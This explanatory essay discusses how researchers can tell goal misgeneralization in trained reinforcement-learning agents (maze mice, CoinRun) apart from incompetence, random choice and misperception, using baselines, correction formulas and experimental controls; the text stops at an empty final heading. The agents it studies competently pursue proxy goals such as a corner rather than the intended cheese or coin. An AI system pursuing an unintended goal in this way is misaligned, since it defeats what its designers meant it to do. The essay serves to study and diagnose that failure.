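# Telling conflicting goals from incompetence, randomness and misperception in trained agents

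## Mixed behaviour and the explanations it admits

A trained agent shows mixed behaviour when it sometimes ends at one candidate goal and sometimes at another. In a well-documented case, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to steer a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). During training the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner, but in the test mazes it could be anywhere. One of the networks takes the mouse to the cheese in some of the test mazes and to the top-right corner in others, although only the cheese ever earned it a reward.

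The most obvious explanation is that training left the network with two competing goals, cheese and corner. The same record could also arise if the mouse has one goal but gets lost in unfamiliar layouts, if its moves are partly random, or if the network fails to register the cheese in some places. These causes call for different remedies, and they cannot be distinguished by counting where the mouse ended up.

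### The maze and the coin

The networks learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when the outcome is one its designer wants, and adjusts its internal settings to make rewarded actions more likely. At every step, the network takes in an image of the maze and outputs a probability for each possible move. This function from observations to action probabilities is the agent's policy. A rollout is one run of the mouse through a maze from start to end. The networks have no memory, so the probabilities depend only on the current image. If the mouse is on the same square of the same maze twice, the probabilities are the same, but the move it makes may differ.

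Langosco and colleagues adapted the mazes from Procgen, a suite of simple video games in which a program generates many different levels. Each maze is one level, and by default they trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. An agent can memorize the turns of a few mazes, but with 100,000 it has to learn something that works in mazes generally. The position of the cheese varied much less. In the basic version it was always in the top-right corner, and in other versions it was placed at random within a region at that corner, with region sizes from 1 to 16. Test levels with cheese anywhere in the maze therefore differ in kind from the training levels, which is called a distribution shift.

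In the basic version, reaching the cheese (the intended goal) and reaching the corner (a proxy goal) earn the same reward on every training level. Reward alone therefore cannot favour either goal, and which one the network pursues depends on which is easier for it to learn. When the cheese was moved elsewhere, the agent trained on this version ignored it and went to the corner. If the cheese can appear in a larger region during training, the corner becomes an imperfect proxy, since a mouse that stayed in the corner square would often miss cheese a few squares away. Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large, although it did better on the fully randomized mazes as the region grew.

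The agent with mixed behaviour comes from the middle of this range. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network from the version with a region of five by five squares. It shows the same policy heading for the corner in two test mazes and for the cheese in two others. In some mazes the agent reaches neither.

The two goals conflict only in some mazes. The generated mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads from the start to the cheese and only one to the corner. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, a mouse with either goal reaches it, and an observer can't tell which goal the mouse has. Otherwise the two routes run together and then split at a single fork, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. An explanation of the mouse's behaviour has to account for which way it turns there.

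Langosco and colleagues built a companion case from CoinRun, another Procgen game. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. Reaching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the run. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, but in testing it was at a random accessible spot. The agent generally ignored the moved coin and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding hazards skilfully. An agent that isn't seeking coins can still run into one on its way right, so collecting the coin is weaker evidence of a coin-seeking goal than it looks.

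### Four accounts of one mouse

Suppose the mouse faces two test mazes. In one, the cheese lies a few squares from the decision square, in the upper half of the maze, and the mouse gets it. In the other, the cheese lies at the end of a long passage in the lower right, and the mouse walks to the top-right corner. At least four explanations fit this behaviour.

The first explanation is that the mouse has conflicting goals. Both goals influence its policy in every maze, but only nearby cheese outweighs the corner. In both mazes, the network registers the cheese and could steer to it. If the experimenter moved the distant cheese towards the fork a few squares at a time, the mouse's choice should flip at some point. Mini and colleagues favour this account of their network because a few distances measured in a maze help to predict where the mouse will go.

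The mouse may be seeking the cheese in both mazes but navigating badly. In training, every rewarded route ended in the top right, and the network had little practice at taking branches that never lead back there. When the cheese is in the lower right, the mouse takes the wrong turn at the fork, carries on as it did in training, and ends up in the top-right corner. On this explanation it is lost, but it looks purposeful because the habits that take it to the corner work well in the mazes it was trained on.

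Chance can produce the same mix of endings without any difference between the mazes. Suppose that in every maze, the policy takes the branch towards the cheese with probability 0.7 and the branch towards the corner with probability 0.3, and that the mouse never turns back. About 70 of 100 runs through one maze would end at the cheese, and so would about 70 of 100 single runs through different mazes. An experimenter who runs each maze once could not tell this mouse from one whose competing goals send it to the cheese in 70 mazes and to the corner in 30, because the totals would be about the same. Only repeated runs of a single maze can distinguish the two, because the ending will sometimes change if the mouse chooses by chance but not if its situation fully determines its choice.

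Finally, the network may misperceive the scene. It has to find the cheese in an image, and in training the cheese only appeared near the top-right corner. Perhaps the network detects cheese in the upper half of a maze but misses it in the lower right. The mouse would then treat the maze with the distant cheese as if it had no cheese, and go to where cheese appeared in training. In that case, it has one goal, navigates well and does not choose at random.

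More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Conflicting goals may lead the policy to give each direction at the fork a middling probability, so that chance decides where the mouse ends up. Or the network may represent distant cheese only weakly, so that the cheese influences the policy less and the mouse goes to the corner. Misperception would then help decide the conflict. A mouse can also choose the cheese at the fork and then get lost. For a real agent, the question may well be how much each cause contributes.

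### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

Researchers commonly sort failures under distribution shift into two classes. In a capability failure, the agent acts incompetently in the new situations, whatever its goal. In goal misgeneralization, it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a correct order, which changed from episode to episode, and it often had an expert partner whose path revealed the order. When the researchers flipped its visual input vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, a capability failure. It showed goal misgeneralization when they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed the bot around the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though it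 could observe its past rewards.

The two groups define goal misgeneralization slightly differently. For Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on a reward function *R* misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward after the shift because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function, *R′*. They also give a formal test of whether a path looks goal-directed. They require only that *R′* be a plausible candidate, even if other goals also fit the behaviour.

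Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. If it is not, they class the case as a capability failure. They provisionally define an agent as capable of a task in a setting if it can be tuned to do the task well there quickly relative to learning it from scratch, for example by further training on a small amount of data. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Neither definition requires the network to contain a representation of the goal.

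The extra condition changes how some cases are classified. A mouse might walk expertly to the corner but be unable to follow a passage into the lower right without long retraining. This is goal misgeneralization under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, but a capability failure under that of Shah and colleagues, because the mouse could not have achieved the intended goal anyway.

A mouse that reaches the cheese in 70 per cent of mazes with a decision square, and the corner in the rest, is hard to classify. The figure is realistic, since the network that Mini and colleagues studied got the cheese in about 71 per cent of such mazes. Langosco and colleagues set no threshold for low reward, so their definition doesn't settle whether 70 per cent counts, and the mouse appears to optimize a different reward function in only three mazes out of ten. The definition of Shah and colleagues has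 a similar problem. If doing a task well means doing it nearly as well as possible, the mouse's behaviour is consistent neither with the cheese goal, which it misses 30 per cent of the time, nor with the corner goal, which it misses 70 per cent of the time. Counting where the mouse ends up also can't establish whether it is capable of fetching the cheese everywhere, which takes a tuning experiment.

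A goal that lists where the mouse went in each maze, such as "fetch the cheese in these mazes, go to the corner in those", can fit any record, even that of a mouse that turns at random. Such a fit is therefore not evidence that the mouse has that goal. Looking only at the runs that ended at the corner has a similar problem, because the random mouse would look like a perfect corner-seeker in those runs. The selection is informative only if an observer can make it before the runs, from some feature of the maze such as the distance to the cheese.

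Shah and colleagues come close to the mixed case in a game they call Monster Gridworld. An agent collects apples for reward, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful, and tested it on 200-step episodes, which are long enough that it often destroys all the monsters. Even then it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though less consistently than an agent that always preferred shields would have. They place its goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and the fully misgeneralized one. That description is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the agent weighs two goals, fails to register that the monsters are gone, or picks some of its targets at random.

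Misperception is also hard to classify because it can occur in both capability failure and goal misgeneralization. In the slides of a talk with the same title as their paper, Langosco, Koch and colleagues illustrate capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose observations they corrupted by changing the contrast. The paper's introduction illustrates *goal misgeneralization* with an agent that might not recognize the coin in a new position and so navigates competently to the wrong place. Both agents fail to register something, but only the second remains competent. The mouse that misses cheese in the lower right resembles the second agent, yet if a researcher repaired its vision, its goal would not need correcting.

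The two-way distinction is older than these experiments. Langosco and colleagues name two 2019 works as perhaps the first to make it explicitly: a report on learned optimization by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and Mikulik's *2-D Robustness*, a short note that grew out of the same collaboration. Mikulik proposed splitting robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working in new situations, into two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended objective. He matched the two kinds of failure to what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had called benign and malign failures in 2018. He also conceded that nobody had an obvious way to measure the two quantities separately.

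One commenter on the note explained why that is hard. If a planner searches badly but an observer assumes that it searches well, the reward function the observer infers from its behaviour will differ from the real one. For example, a mouse that takes a wrong turn on its way to the cheese can look like a mouse that took the right turn towards something else. The commenter did not think this made the division useless, because researchers usually have more evidence about a system than a record of its behaviour. They can, for instance, adjust the system slightly and see what changes.

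### Why the diagnosis matters

Fixing one cause of failure can make the effects of another worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans using two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model scores the predicted states. The agent compares possible sequences of actions and carries out one that scores well. A better transition model will probably help if the agent fails because its predictions are poor, but it could do harm if the reward model is systematically biased, because the agent will then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

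Suppose the mouse has such a planner, and its reward model scores the cheese correctly but its transition model mistakes some walls for openings. The mouse runs into dead ends, and a more accurate transition model gets it to the cheese more often. Suppose instead that the reward model gives its highest score to the corner. With the faulty transition model, the mouse strays on its way to the corner and sometimes stumbles on the cheese. With a perfect transition model, it goes straight to the corner and gets the cheese only when the cheese lies on the route, so the improvement makes it reach the cheese less often.

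The real maze agent has no such separate parts. A single network turns images into action probabilities, so an engineer cannot improve its model of the maze while leaving its goal alone. Ngo and colleagues use the planning agent to aid intuition. They think a single network could represent predictions and goals implicitly, but they leave open the extent to which existing networks do so.

An agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can also do worse than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues' agent earned a heavily negative reward when it followed the misleading bot around the spheres, whereas doing nothing or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Mikulik suggests that, for some systems, a designer might prefer one that is totally confused in new situations to one that competently pursues the wrong objective. A developer who mistakes goal misgeneralization for clumsiness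 and trains the clumsiness away loses whatever protection the confusion provided.

More varied training can fix a failure without revealing its cause, because it can address several causes at once. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better at pursuing the moved coin in CoinRun when the coin had been placed at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Those levels reward reaching the coin rather than the right-hand end, so they can change the agent's goal. They also give the agent practice in reaching unusual spots and in recognizing a coin against unfamiliar surroundings. An agent that improves after such training may therefore have lacked the right goal, the skill to reach the coin or the ability to recognize it.

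## Counting outcomes: accidental contacts and agents that reach neither goal

A competent agent with a single goal may touch an object only because it is on the way to somewhere else. An agent may also stop at neither goal, and an experimenter who records only two outcomes must then count that run as one of them. Either problem can make the record look mixed even when none of the four explanations applies.

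### Contacts on the way

Accidental contacts can have a very large effect in CoinRun. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, as Langosco and colleagues had done, and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, which on its own suggests an agent that wants the coin somewhat more often than not.

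For comparison, they built an agent that ignores the coin. It switches randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, and it got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time. They think the trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck, since an agent that gets further passes more coins. They also observed the trained agent carrying on past the coin. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

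Langosco and colleagues had used a different baseline, which was how often a policy that ignores the coin would still hit it. In principle this is a better control than the random mover, because a policy can ignore the coin and still be good at surviving. Their trained agent missed the coin and ran to the end less often than this baseline implies, even when every training level had the coin at the end. The agent may have been weakly attracted to the coin. Early deaths could also explain the result, unless the baseline allows for them, because a run counts as a miss only if the agent reaches the end. The two groups' figures are not directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the earlier one, and that one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed the difference in baselines.

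The choice of baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. Armstrong and colleagues tested a proprietary algorithm, ACE, which uses unrewarded experience in the test levels to form two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. An agent they trained on the coin candidate got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. They call this a more than fourfold improvement, because this agent beats the random mover by 16.20 points and the standard agent beats the random mover by only 3.63. If the baseline were instead a more skilful coin-blind agent that scored 58 per cent, the same two results would be a twelvefold improvement. The gap between the two trained agents is 12.57 points whatever the baseline.

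They also trained an agent to maximize the average of the two candidates, so it has two goals by design. It got the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels, only about six points more than the agent that ignores coins, so counting coins is a weak way to tell an agent with two goals from an agent with one.

### Correcting for accidental contact

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured accidental contact in mazes with two objects. They trained agents to reach a yellow line, then tested them in small mazes with other pairs of objects, such as a yellow gem and a red line. They defined an agent's preference for an object as the share of runs in which it touched that object first. To find out how often such a touch was accidental, they put an agent in mazes with the yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible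 object about 20 per cent of the time on its way to the line, so they treated a score of 80 per cent as a full preference.

The same reasoning gives a correction for scores in between. Suppose that an agent heads for object A in a share *q* of levels and for object B in the rest. Whichever it heads for, it touches the other object first with probability *c*. The agent touches A first if it heads for A and avoids B, or if it heads for B and runs into A. The observed share *o* is therefore

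*o* = *q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*c*,

which rearranges to

*q* = (*o* − *c*) / (1 − 2*c*).

With *c* = 0.2, an observed share of 68 per cent means that the agent heads for A in 0.48/0.6, or 80 per cent, of levels. An observed 80 per cent becomes 100, and an observed 50 per cent stays at 50. Accidental contact moves scores towards 50 per cent, so agents look more evenly divided between the goals than they are. It cannot make an agent with a preference score 50 per cent unless *c* is itself 0.5, and in that case the formula divides by zero because the score would be 50 per cent whichever goal the agent headed for. Several of the first 100 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained were competent but had no preference between the gem and the red line, and accidental contact does not account for this.

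The corrected figure is less certain than the observed one, because dividing by 0.6 multiplies the sampling error by about 1.7. It is also sensitive to errors in *c*. The observed 68 per cent would be corrected to 76 per cent if the accidental rate were 0.15, and to 86 per cent if it were 0.25. An observed share well above 80 per cent would give an impossible *q* greater than one. This would suggest that the value used for *c* is too high for that agent, perhaps because the agent steers around the other object.

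The formula also assumes that accidents are equally likely in both directions. This is reasonable if the experimenter places both objects at random in the same way and the agent navigates equally well to each. It fails in CoinRun, where an agent on its way to the right-hand end often hits the coin but an agent on its way to the coin does not normally reach the end first. With separate rates, *c*<sub>A</sub> for touching A on the way to B and *c*<sub>B</sub> for the reverse, the correction becomes

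*q* = (*o* − *c*<sub>A</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>A</sub> − *c*<sub>B</sub>).

If A is the coin, the random mover's score gives *c*<sub>A</sub> = 0.555, and *c*<sub>B</sub> is roughly zero. The standard agent's score of 59.13 per cent then means that it heads for the coin in about 8 per cent of levels, or fewer if a skilful coin-blind agent would hit more coins than the random mover.

For the ACE agent, the same calculation gives 36 per cent, which is implausibly low for an agent whose training rewarded only its estimate of coin-collecting. The formula assumes that an agent always reaches whatever it heads for, or else touches the other object by accident. An agent that dies on its way to the coin breaks this assumption, and the calculation counts it as having headed for the right-hand end.

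### Runs that reach neither goal

According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, a level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. While the coin is at the right-hand end, a run that lasts all 1,000 steps is a failure. Once an experimenter moves the coin, reaching the right-hand end no longer ends the level, so a character that runs skilfully to the far wall also uses up its 1,000 steps. A character that never gets past the first monster does the same, and only the character's final position distinguishes the two cases. Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent doing both. In one level it ends up at the right-hand wall, and in another it is stuck on the left, where it would not go near the monsters.

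Langosco and colleagues counted runs in which the agent died or got stuck separately from runs in which it missed the coin and reached the end. However, they measured the first rate on the training levels, where the coin was typically at the end, and the second on the test levels, where the coin was placed at random. Because the rates come from different sets of runs, subtracting both from 100 per cent would not give the share of runs in which the agent got the coin.

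Mazes have the same problem with time limits. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses mazes in which the proxy goal is the top-left corner and a run ends when the agent reaches the cheese or after 128 steps. A perfect corner-seeker could go to the corner and stay there until time runs out. In some mazes, walls block every path from the agent's starting position to the corner, so all policies pursue the corner equally well because none can reach it. Such a maze still counts as a distinguishing level, meaning one in which an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and do badly by the intended goal, but an agent's wandering there is no evidence that it has the corner as its goal.

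Mini and colleagues recorded only whether the mouse reached the cheese, which it did in 71 per cent of runs. They describe their statistical analysis as predicting whether the mouse goes to the cheese or to the corner, but it sometimes reaches neither. The share of runs that ended at the corner is therefore at most 29 per cent, and could be a good deal lower.

Suppose one mouse reaches the cheese in 71 of 100 mazes and the corner in 29. Another reaches the cheese in 71 and the corner in 5, and gets stuck in 24. If runs are recorded only as "cheese" or "not cheese", the two mice have identical results. But the second mouse chose the cheese in 93 per cent of the runs in which it reached either goal, so most of its apparent corner-seeking is a failure to reach either one. If it gets stuck mainly when the cheese is far away, distance will predict its "not cheese" runs, just as it would for a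 mouse that gives up distant cheese for the corner.

The experimenter therefore needs at least three outcomes: intended goal, proxy goal and neither. In CoinRun, the last is worth dividing into deaths and runs that time out before the end. Leaving out the "neither" runs could bias the result, because they may not be a fair sample. If the second mouse got stuck only after it had turned towards the corner, the 93 per cent would greatly overstate its preference for cheese.

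Experimenters also need a rule for how close the agent must get to count as reaching the proxy goal. In one maze illustrated by Mini and colleagues, the mouse heads for the top right but stops short of the corner. This run reached neither goal if only the corner square counts, but it might qualify as a success for the proxy if the whole five-by-five region where the cheese appeared in training counts. An experimenter who chooses the rule after seeing the runs can change how they are classified.

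Some of these difficulties disappear if the experimenter records the agent's first move from the decision square instead of where it ends up. Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner did this in hand-edited mazes, as a follow-up to their statistics on the same network. They looked at the probability that the mouse's first move was towards the cheese, because a long route gives the mouse more chances to go wrong after it has chosen. The first move does not show whether the mouse could have completed the route, so the experimenter still needs to record the ending too.

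### Removing forced contacts

In a maze without loops, one object can block the only path to another. Mini and colleagues therefore discarded mazes without a decision square. They also excluded mazes where the cheese was in the region where it had appeared in training. Together, these rules removed 4,761 of 10,000 sampled mazes. If the mouse had reached the cheese in all of the removed mazes, including them would have raised its overall score from 71 to 85 per cent without adding evidence about its goal.

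Langosco and colleagues faced the same problem in the original test with the yellow gem and the red line. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, sometimes had to cross the red line to get to the gem. They excluded those runs, and the agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of the rest (*n* = 102), with a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later attributed this preference largely to how the agents detect colour.

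The exclusion that Langosco and colleagues describe works in only one direction. If the gem blocks the only passage to the red line, an agent pursuing the line has to touch the gem first, and the run counts in favour of the gem. They do not mention removing such runs, though doing so would probably not change the conclusion. Even if 20 of the 102 runs were of this kind, the agent would have chosen the gem in about 71 of the other 82, or 87 per cent.

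Ramanauskas and Şimşek instead removed the dead ends from the mazes, so that an agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. Their figure of 20 per cent for accidental contacts comes from these mazes, where such contacts still happen because an agent that does not care about an object has no reason to detour around it. They also ended the run when the agent touched either object and gave each object a different reward, so the reward shows which one the agent touched first.

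This design makes it easy to test many agents, but it has drawbacks. Mazes without dead ends offer fewer places to get lost, and a preference measured in them may not hold in the original mazes. In the five-by-five mazes used in the paper, even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out. Its runs are therefore rarely counted as "neither", and it can look like a competent agent with no preference. The paper also reports the length of the runs as a measure of competence, to catch such cases.

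Ending the run at first contact also hides what the agent would have done next. An agent heading for the far wall might have run over a coin and kept going, but because the level ends at the coin, the run looks the same as that of an agent seeking the coin. An agent that pursues both objects can never collect both. An experimenter could let the run continue after contact and see whether the agent stays, turns back or heads for the other object. But training runs always ended when the agent reached its target, so it has no experience of what comes afterwards, and its behaviour there may be weak evidence of what it was pursuing before.

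## Failed navigation in unfamiliar layouts

A mouse that seeks only the cheese may get lost on some routes and end up at the corner out of habit. The routes it fails on depend on what it practised in training. There, the network had to work out which passage led to the cheese only over the last few squares, so it may have learned to trace a passage from the cheese back to a fork only when the passage is short.

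Such a mouse reaches the cheese when it is only four squares beyond the decision square of a test maze. When the cheese is thirty squares beyond, the network detects it but cannot compute which branch leads to it, so the mouse follows its habit of heading up and to the right and ends up in the corner.

On this account, the mouse should fail more often when the route to the cheese is harder, for example because it has more forks or leads away from the cheese before turning back. The mouse should also make mistakes that serve neither goal, such as detours, loops and stops in dead ends. A network without memory is especially likely to get stuck. If its most likely move is to step right on one square and left on the next, the mouse goes back and forth until a less likely move breaks the cycle. Langosco and colleagues saw their agent trained on yellow lines occasionally get stuck in a corner.

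Goal conflict instead predicts direct routes to the corner and few runs that reach neither goal. But the two accounts' predictions overlap. Longer routes tend to have more forks, so both accounts predict that the mouse will miss distant cheese more often. And if the mouse's only error is a wrong turn at the decision square, its route to the corner is as direct as that of a mouse pursuing the corner. Experimenters therefore need to test the agent's abilities separately from where it goes.

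### Levels that separate the goals

Several of these tests depend on whether a level rewards the two goals differently, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines formally. Let *R* be the reward function for the intended goal and *R′* the one for the proxy goal. The return *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(π, θ) is the total reward that policy π earns on average in level θ, with later rewards counting for slightly less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes *V*<sub>*R′*</sub>(π, θ) also maximizes *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(π, θ). For a constant *C* ≥ 0, it is *C*-distinguishing if at least one policy π maximizes *V*<sub>*R′*</sub>(π, θ) and yet

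*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(π, θ) < max<sub>π′</sub> *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(π′, θ) − *C*.

With *C* = 0, every level belongs to exactly one of the two classes. A larger *C* restricts the distinguishing class to levels where pursuing the proxy can lose more reward.

In the game Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is worth 1 and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. Suppose each step after the first multiplies the value of the cheese by 0.999, and the shortest route to it takes 20 steps. The best possible return is then 0.999<sup>19</sup>, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there pursues the proxy perfectly but earns nothing, so the level is *C*-distinguishing for every *C* below 0.98. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing.

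A level can count as distinguishing without revealing the mouse's goal if the cheese blocks the only passage to the corner, as with mazes whose corner is walled off. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies are equally good by the proxy, but a mouse seeking the corner would run into the cheese just as one seeking the cheese would.

### Competence where the goals agree

The simplest control is to test the agent in new levels generated the same way as the training levels, as Langosco and colleagues did when they measured deaths and stuck runs in CoinRun. A good score shows that the agent can handle ordinary obstacles and has not merely memorized its training levels, but it does not show that the agent can handle the layouts in which its behaviour is mixed.

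Non-distinguishing levels can differ from the training levels in other ways, so they can be made harder to navigate. An experimenter can leave the cheese in the corner and add walls, lengthen the route or start the mouse somewhere unusual. Both goals still require the same route, so conflict between them cannot explain a failure. If the mouse starts to miss the cheese when the route has more than a certain number of forks, it probably has trouble with equally complicated routes in other levels.

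In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, researchers trained agents on different mixtures of distinguishing and non-distinguishing levels. With the standard method, which draws training levels from a fixed mixture, agents in Cheese in the Corner did badly in distinguishing levels unless about 10 per cent of their training levels were distinguishing. To justify calling this goal misgeneralization, the researchers had to show that the agents were not simply incompetent, so they combined performance in non-distinguishing levels with a measure of how well the agents pursued the proxy.

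The researchers therefore ran two checks for each training mixture. They measured the agents' return in 256 non-distinguishing levels, and they scored the agents by the proxy goal in 256 distinguishing levels, giving 1 point when the mouse first stepped into the corner. The agents had never received this proxy reward in training. In Cheese in the Corner, the agents achieved high return in non-distinguishing levels whatever the mixture. In distinguishing levels, agents that collected less cheese tended to reach the corner more often. The researchers concluded that these agents had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy.

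The paper plots these returns and describes them as high without stating values, and a perfect score would be well below 1. The generator places walls at random, and no route leads to the cheese in about 18 per cent of non-distinguishing levels and 7 per cent of distinguishing ones, so even a perfect cheese-seeker could collect it in only about 82 and 93 per cent of levels respectively. The maximum is lower for the corner. According to the researchers' description of the generator, each square in a distinguishing level, including the corner, has a 25 per cent chance of being a wall. If the corner is open, the mouse can reach it about as often as it can reach cheese placed there. A perfect corner-seeker would therefore succeed in roughly 0.75 × 0.82, or 62 per cent, of distinguishing levels, which means a proxy return of 0.6 would be close to perfect.

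The two checks count strongly against general incompetence. An agent that navigated badly in distinguishing levels would fail to reach the cheese, but it would not reach the corner any more often. However, a mouse that goes to the corner out of habit whenever it cannot find a route to the cheese would pass both checks.

### Direct routes and stuck runs

The length of a run partly indicates whether the agent was navigating or moving at random. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes of five by five squares, a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, while a random agent took 96.

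A mean step count can hide the fact that an agent is perfect in most levels and stuck in the rest. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that such an agent could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4, though they rarely saw this in practice. If a stuck run lasts 500 steps, the limit in the original version of the environment, a mean of 200 corresponds to an agent that takes 4 steps in about 60 per cent of levels and gets stuck in the other 40. An agent stuck in only 19 per cent of levels has a mean of 98, about the same as the random agent's, even though it goes straight to an object in the rest.

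Failed navigation predicts mixed behaviour, with the agent finishing some runs and getting stuck in others. The median run length and the share of runs that hit the time limit reveal this split, and plotting run length against route difficulty shows the difficulty at which the agent starts to fail. A random agent is an imperfect baseline for stuck runs because it eventually wanders out of most dead ends, while a stuck agent may not. One of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained did worse than random with certain pairs of coloured lines.

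In larger mazes, the shortest route is a better baseline than a random agent's performance. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route to the place where the run ended, divided by the number of steps the agent took. If the shortest route is 4 steps, a random agent that takes 96 has an efficiency of about 4 per cent. An experimenter can calculate path efficiency separately for runs that end at the cheese and runs that end at the corner. If the corner runs contain many loops and detours, the mouse was probably lost for part of the way. If they are as direct as the cheese runs, the experimenter can rule out aimless wandering, but not a habitual wrong turn.

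A formal test by Langosco and colleagues has the same limitation. It compares the probability of a path if the agent is heading for some square with its probability under an arbitrary policy, averaging over the possible squares and policies. They tried it on constructed paths in a small gridworld. One agent walked to where its target had been in training, and by the test, its path was about eight million times as probable for a goal-seeker as for an arbitrary policy. Another had memorized a single route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The test gave it a 7 per cent probability of being goal-directed. The test therefore distinguishes a direct path from a stuck one, but it would score a mouse that went straight to the corner out of habit as goal-directed.

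### Whether skill at reaching the corner extends to the cheese

The controls so far all show that the agent can get to the corner, but none shows that it can get to distant cheese, which may need different skills. The network may be able to reach the corner just by preferring branches that lead towards it and backing out of dead ends. To reach cheese at an arbitrary square, it has to find the cheese in the image, work out which passages lead from the mouse to the cheese, and sometimes move away from both the cheese and the corner.

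*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes agents whose skill did not carry over to new levels. In the game Keys and Chests, a mouse earns reward for opening chests and uses up a key on each one. Agents trained only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests did not achieve high return in levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, though the mazes, objects and reward were the same. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the agents never saw such levels in training. An agent trained only with cheese in the corner might be equally unprepared for cheese elsewhere.

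In Cheese in the Corner, the return of agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels is the benchmark for those levels, so the mazes are not too hard for a network of that kind with that amount of training. But a particular corner-seeking agent, trained on different levels, may not have learned to navigate them.

The objection is much weaker when the proxy goal is an object that can appear anywhere. In Cheese on a Dish, another game in the same study, most training levels have the cheese and a dish together on a random square. The test levels place them on separate random squares. An agent that goes to the dish in these levels can find its way to targets all over the maze, and the routes to the cheese are no harder on average. Failed navigation therefore cannot easily explain why it reaches the dish and not the cheese. Agents trained with the standard method avoided going to the dish instead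 of the cheese once about 1 per cent of their training levels had the two objects apart. Below that proportion, they tended to collect the dish. They might still have failed to register the cheese, particularly as the researchers had made the dish more conspicuous by including six copies of its position in the agent's input.

The network that Mini and colleagues studied falls somewhere between these cases. It often collected cheese outside the region where cheese had appeared in training, so it must have some skill at reaching unfamiliar places. Whether that skill extends to the mazes where it missed the cheese still needs to be tested.

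### Distant cheese without a rival goal

The most direct test is to remove the other goal and keep the cheese as far away as before. If the mouse then fetches the cheese along the same route, the route was not too difficult for it. If it still fails, the competing goal was not the only obstacle.

When the rival is an object, the experimenter can easily run each maze twice, once with the dish and once without, keeping the walls, the cheese and the mouse's starting point the same. The mouse has rarely or never seen cheese without a dish nearby, so the dish-free maze is also unfamiliar, and success in it is more informative than failure.

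An experimenter cannot remove a corner in the same way. If a wall closes the passage to the corner, the corner stays in the image, and a mouse drawn towards it may press against the new wall and appear stuck. The wall also removes a wrong turn that a lost mouse could have taken, so it makes the maze easier as well as removing the conflict. To compensate, the experimenter could open a dead end of similar length that leads away from the corner. A lost mouse should enter this dead end about as often as it took the old passage, but a mouse that had been choosing the corner should not.

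Another test is to start the mouse just beyond the decision square, on the branch that leads to the cheese. The remaining route is nearly as long as before, but the mouse no longer has to find the right branch. If it follows the passage to the cheese, it can navigate that part of the route. If it turns back and walks straight to the corner, the corner is probably attracting it. Wandering or getting stuck would suggest that it is lost.

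Cheese in the Corner came close to a matched-distance comparison by testing agents in 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, varying only the position of the cheese. It mapped the results for one agent from each training setup, colouring each square by the return the agent earned with the cheese there. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels, or with more advanced methods for selecting levels, generally collected the cheese from more squares. Some maps had blind spots, the paper's term for cheese positions where an agent did poorly.

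Such a map lets an observer compare cheese positions at the same distance along the passages. If the agent fails at nearly all squares more than 15 steps away, in every direction, the length of the route would explain the failures well. If it succeeds at 20 steps toward the corner but fails at 10 steps in the other direction, length alone would be a poor explanation. Goal conflict would explain this second pattern, but so would a lack of practice at leaving the usual route. The maps cannot distinguish between these two explanations because the corner was in the same place in all 122 levels.

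### Revealing a skill by further training

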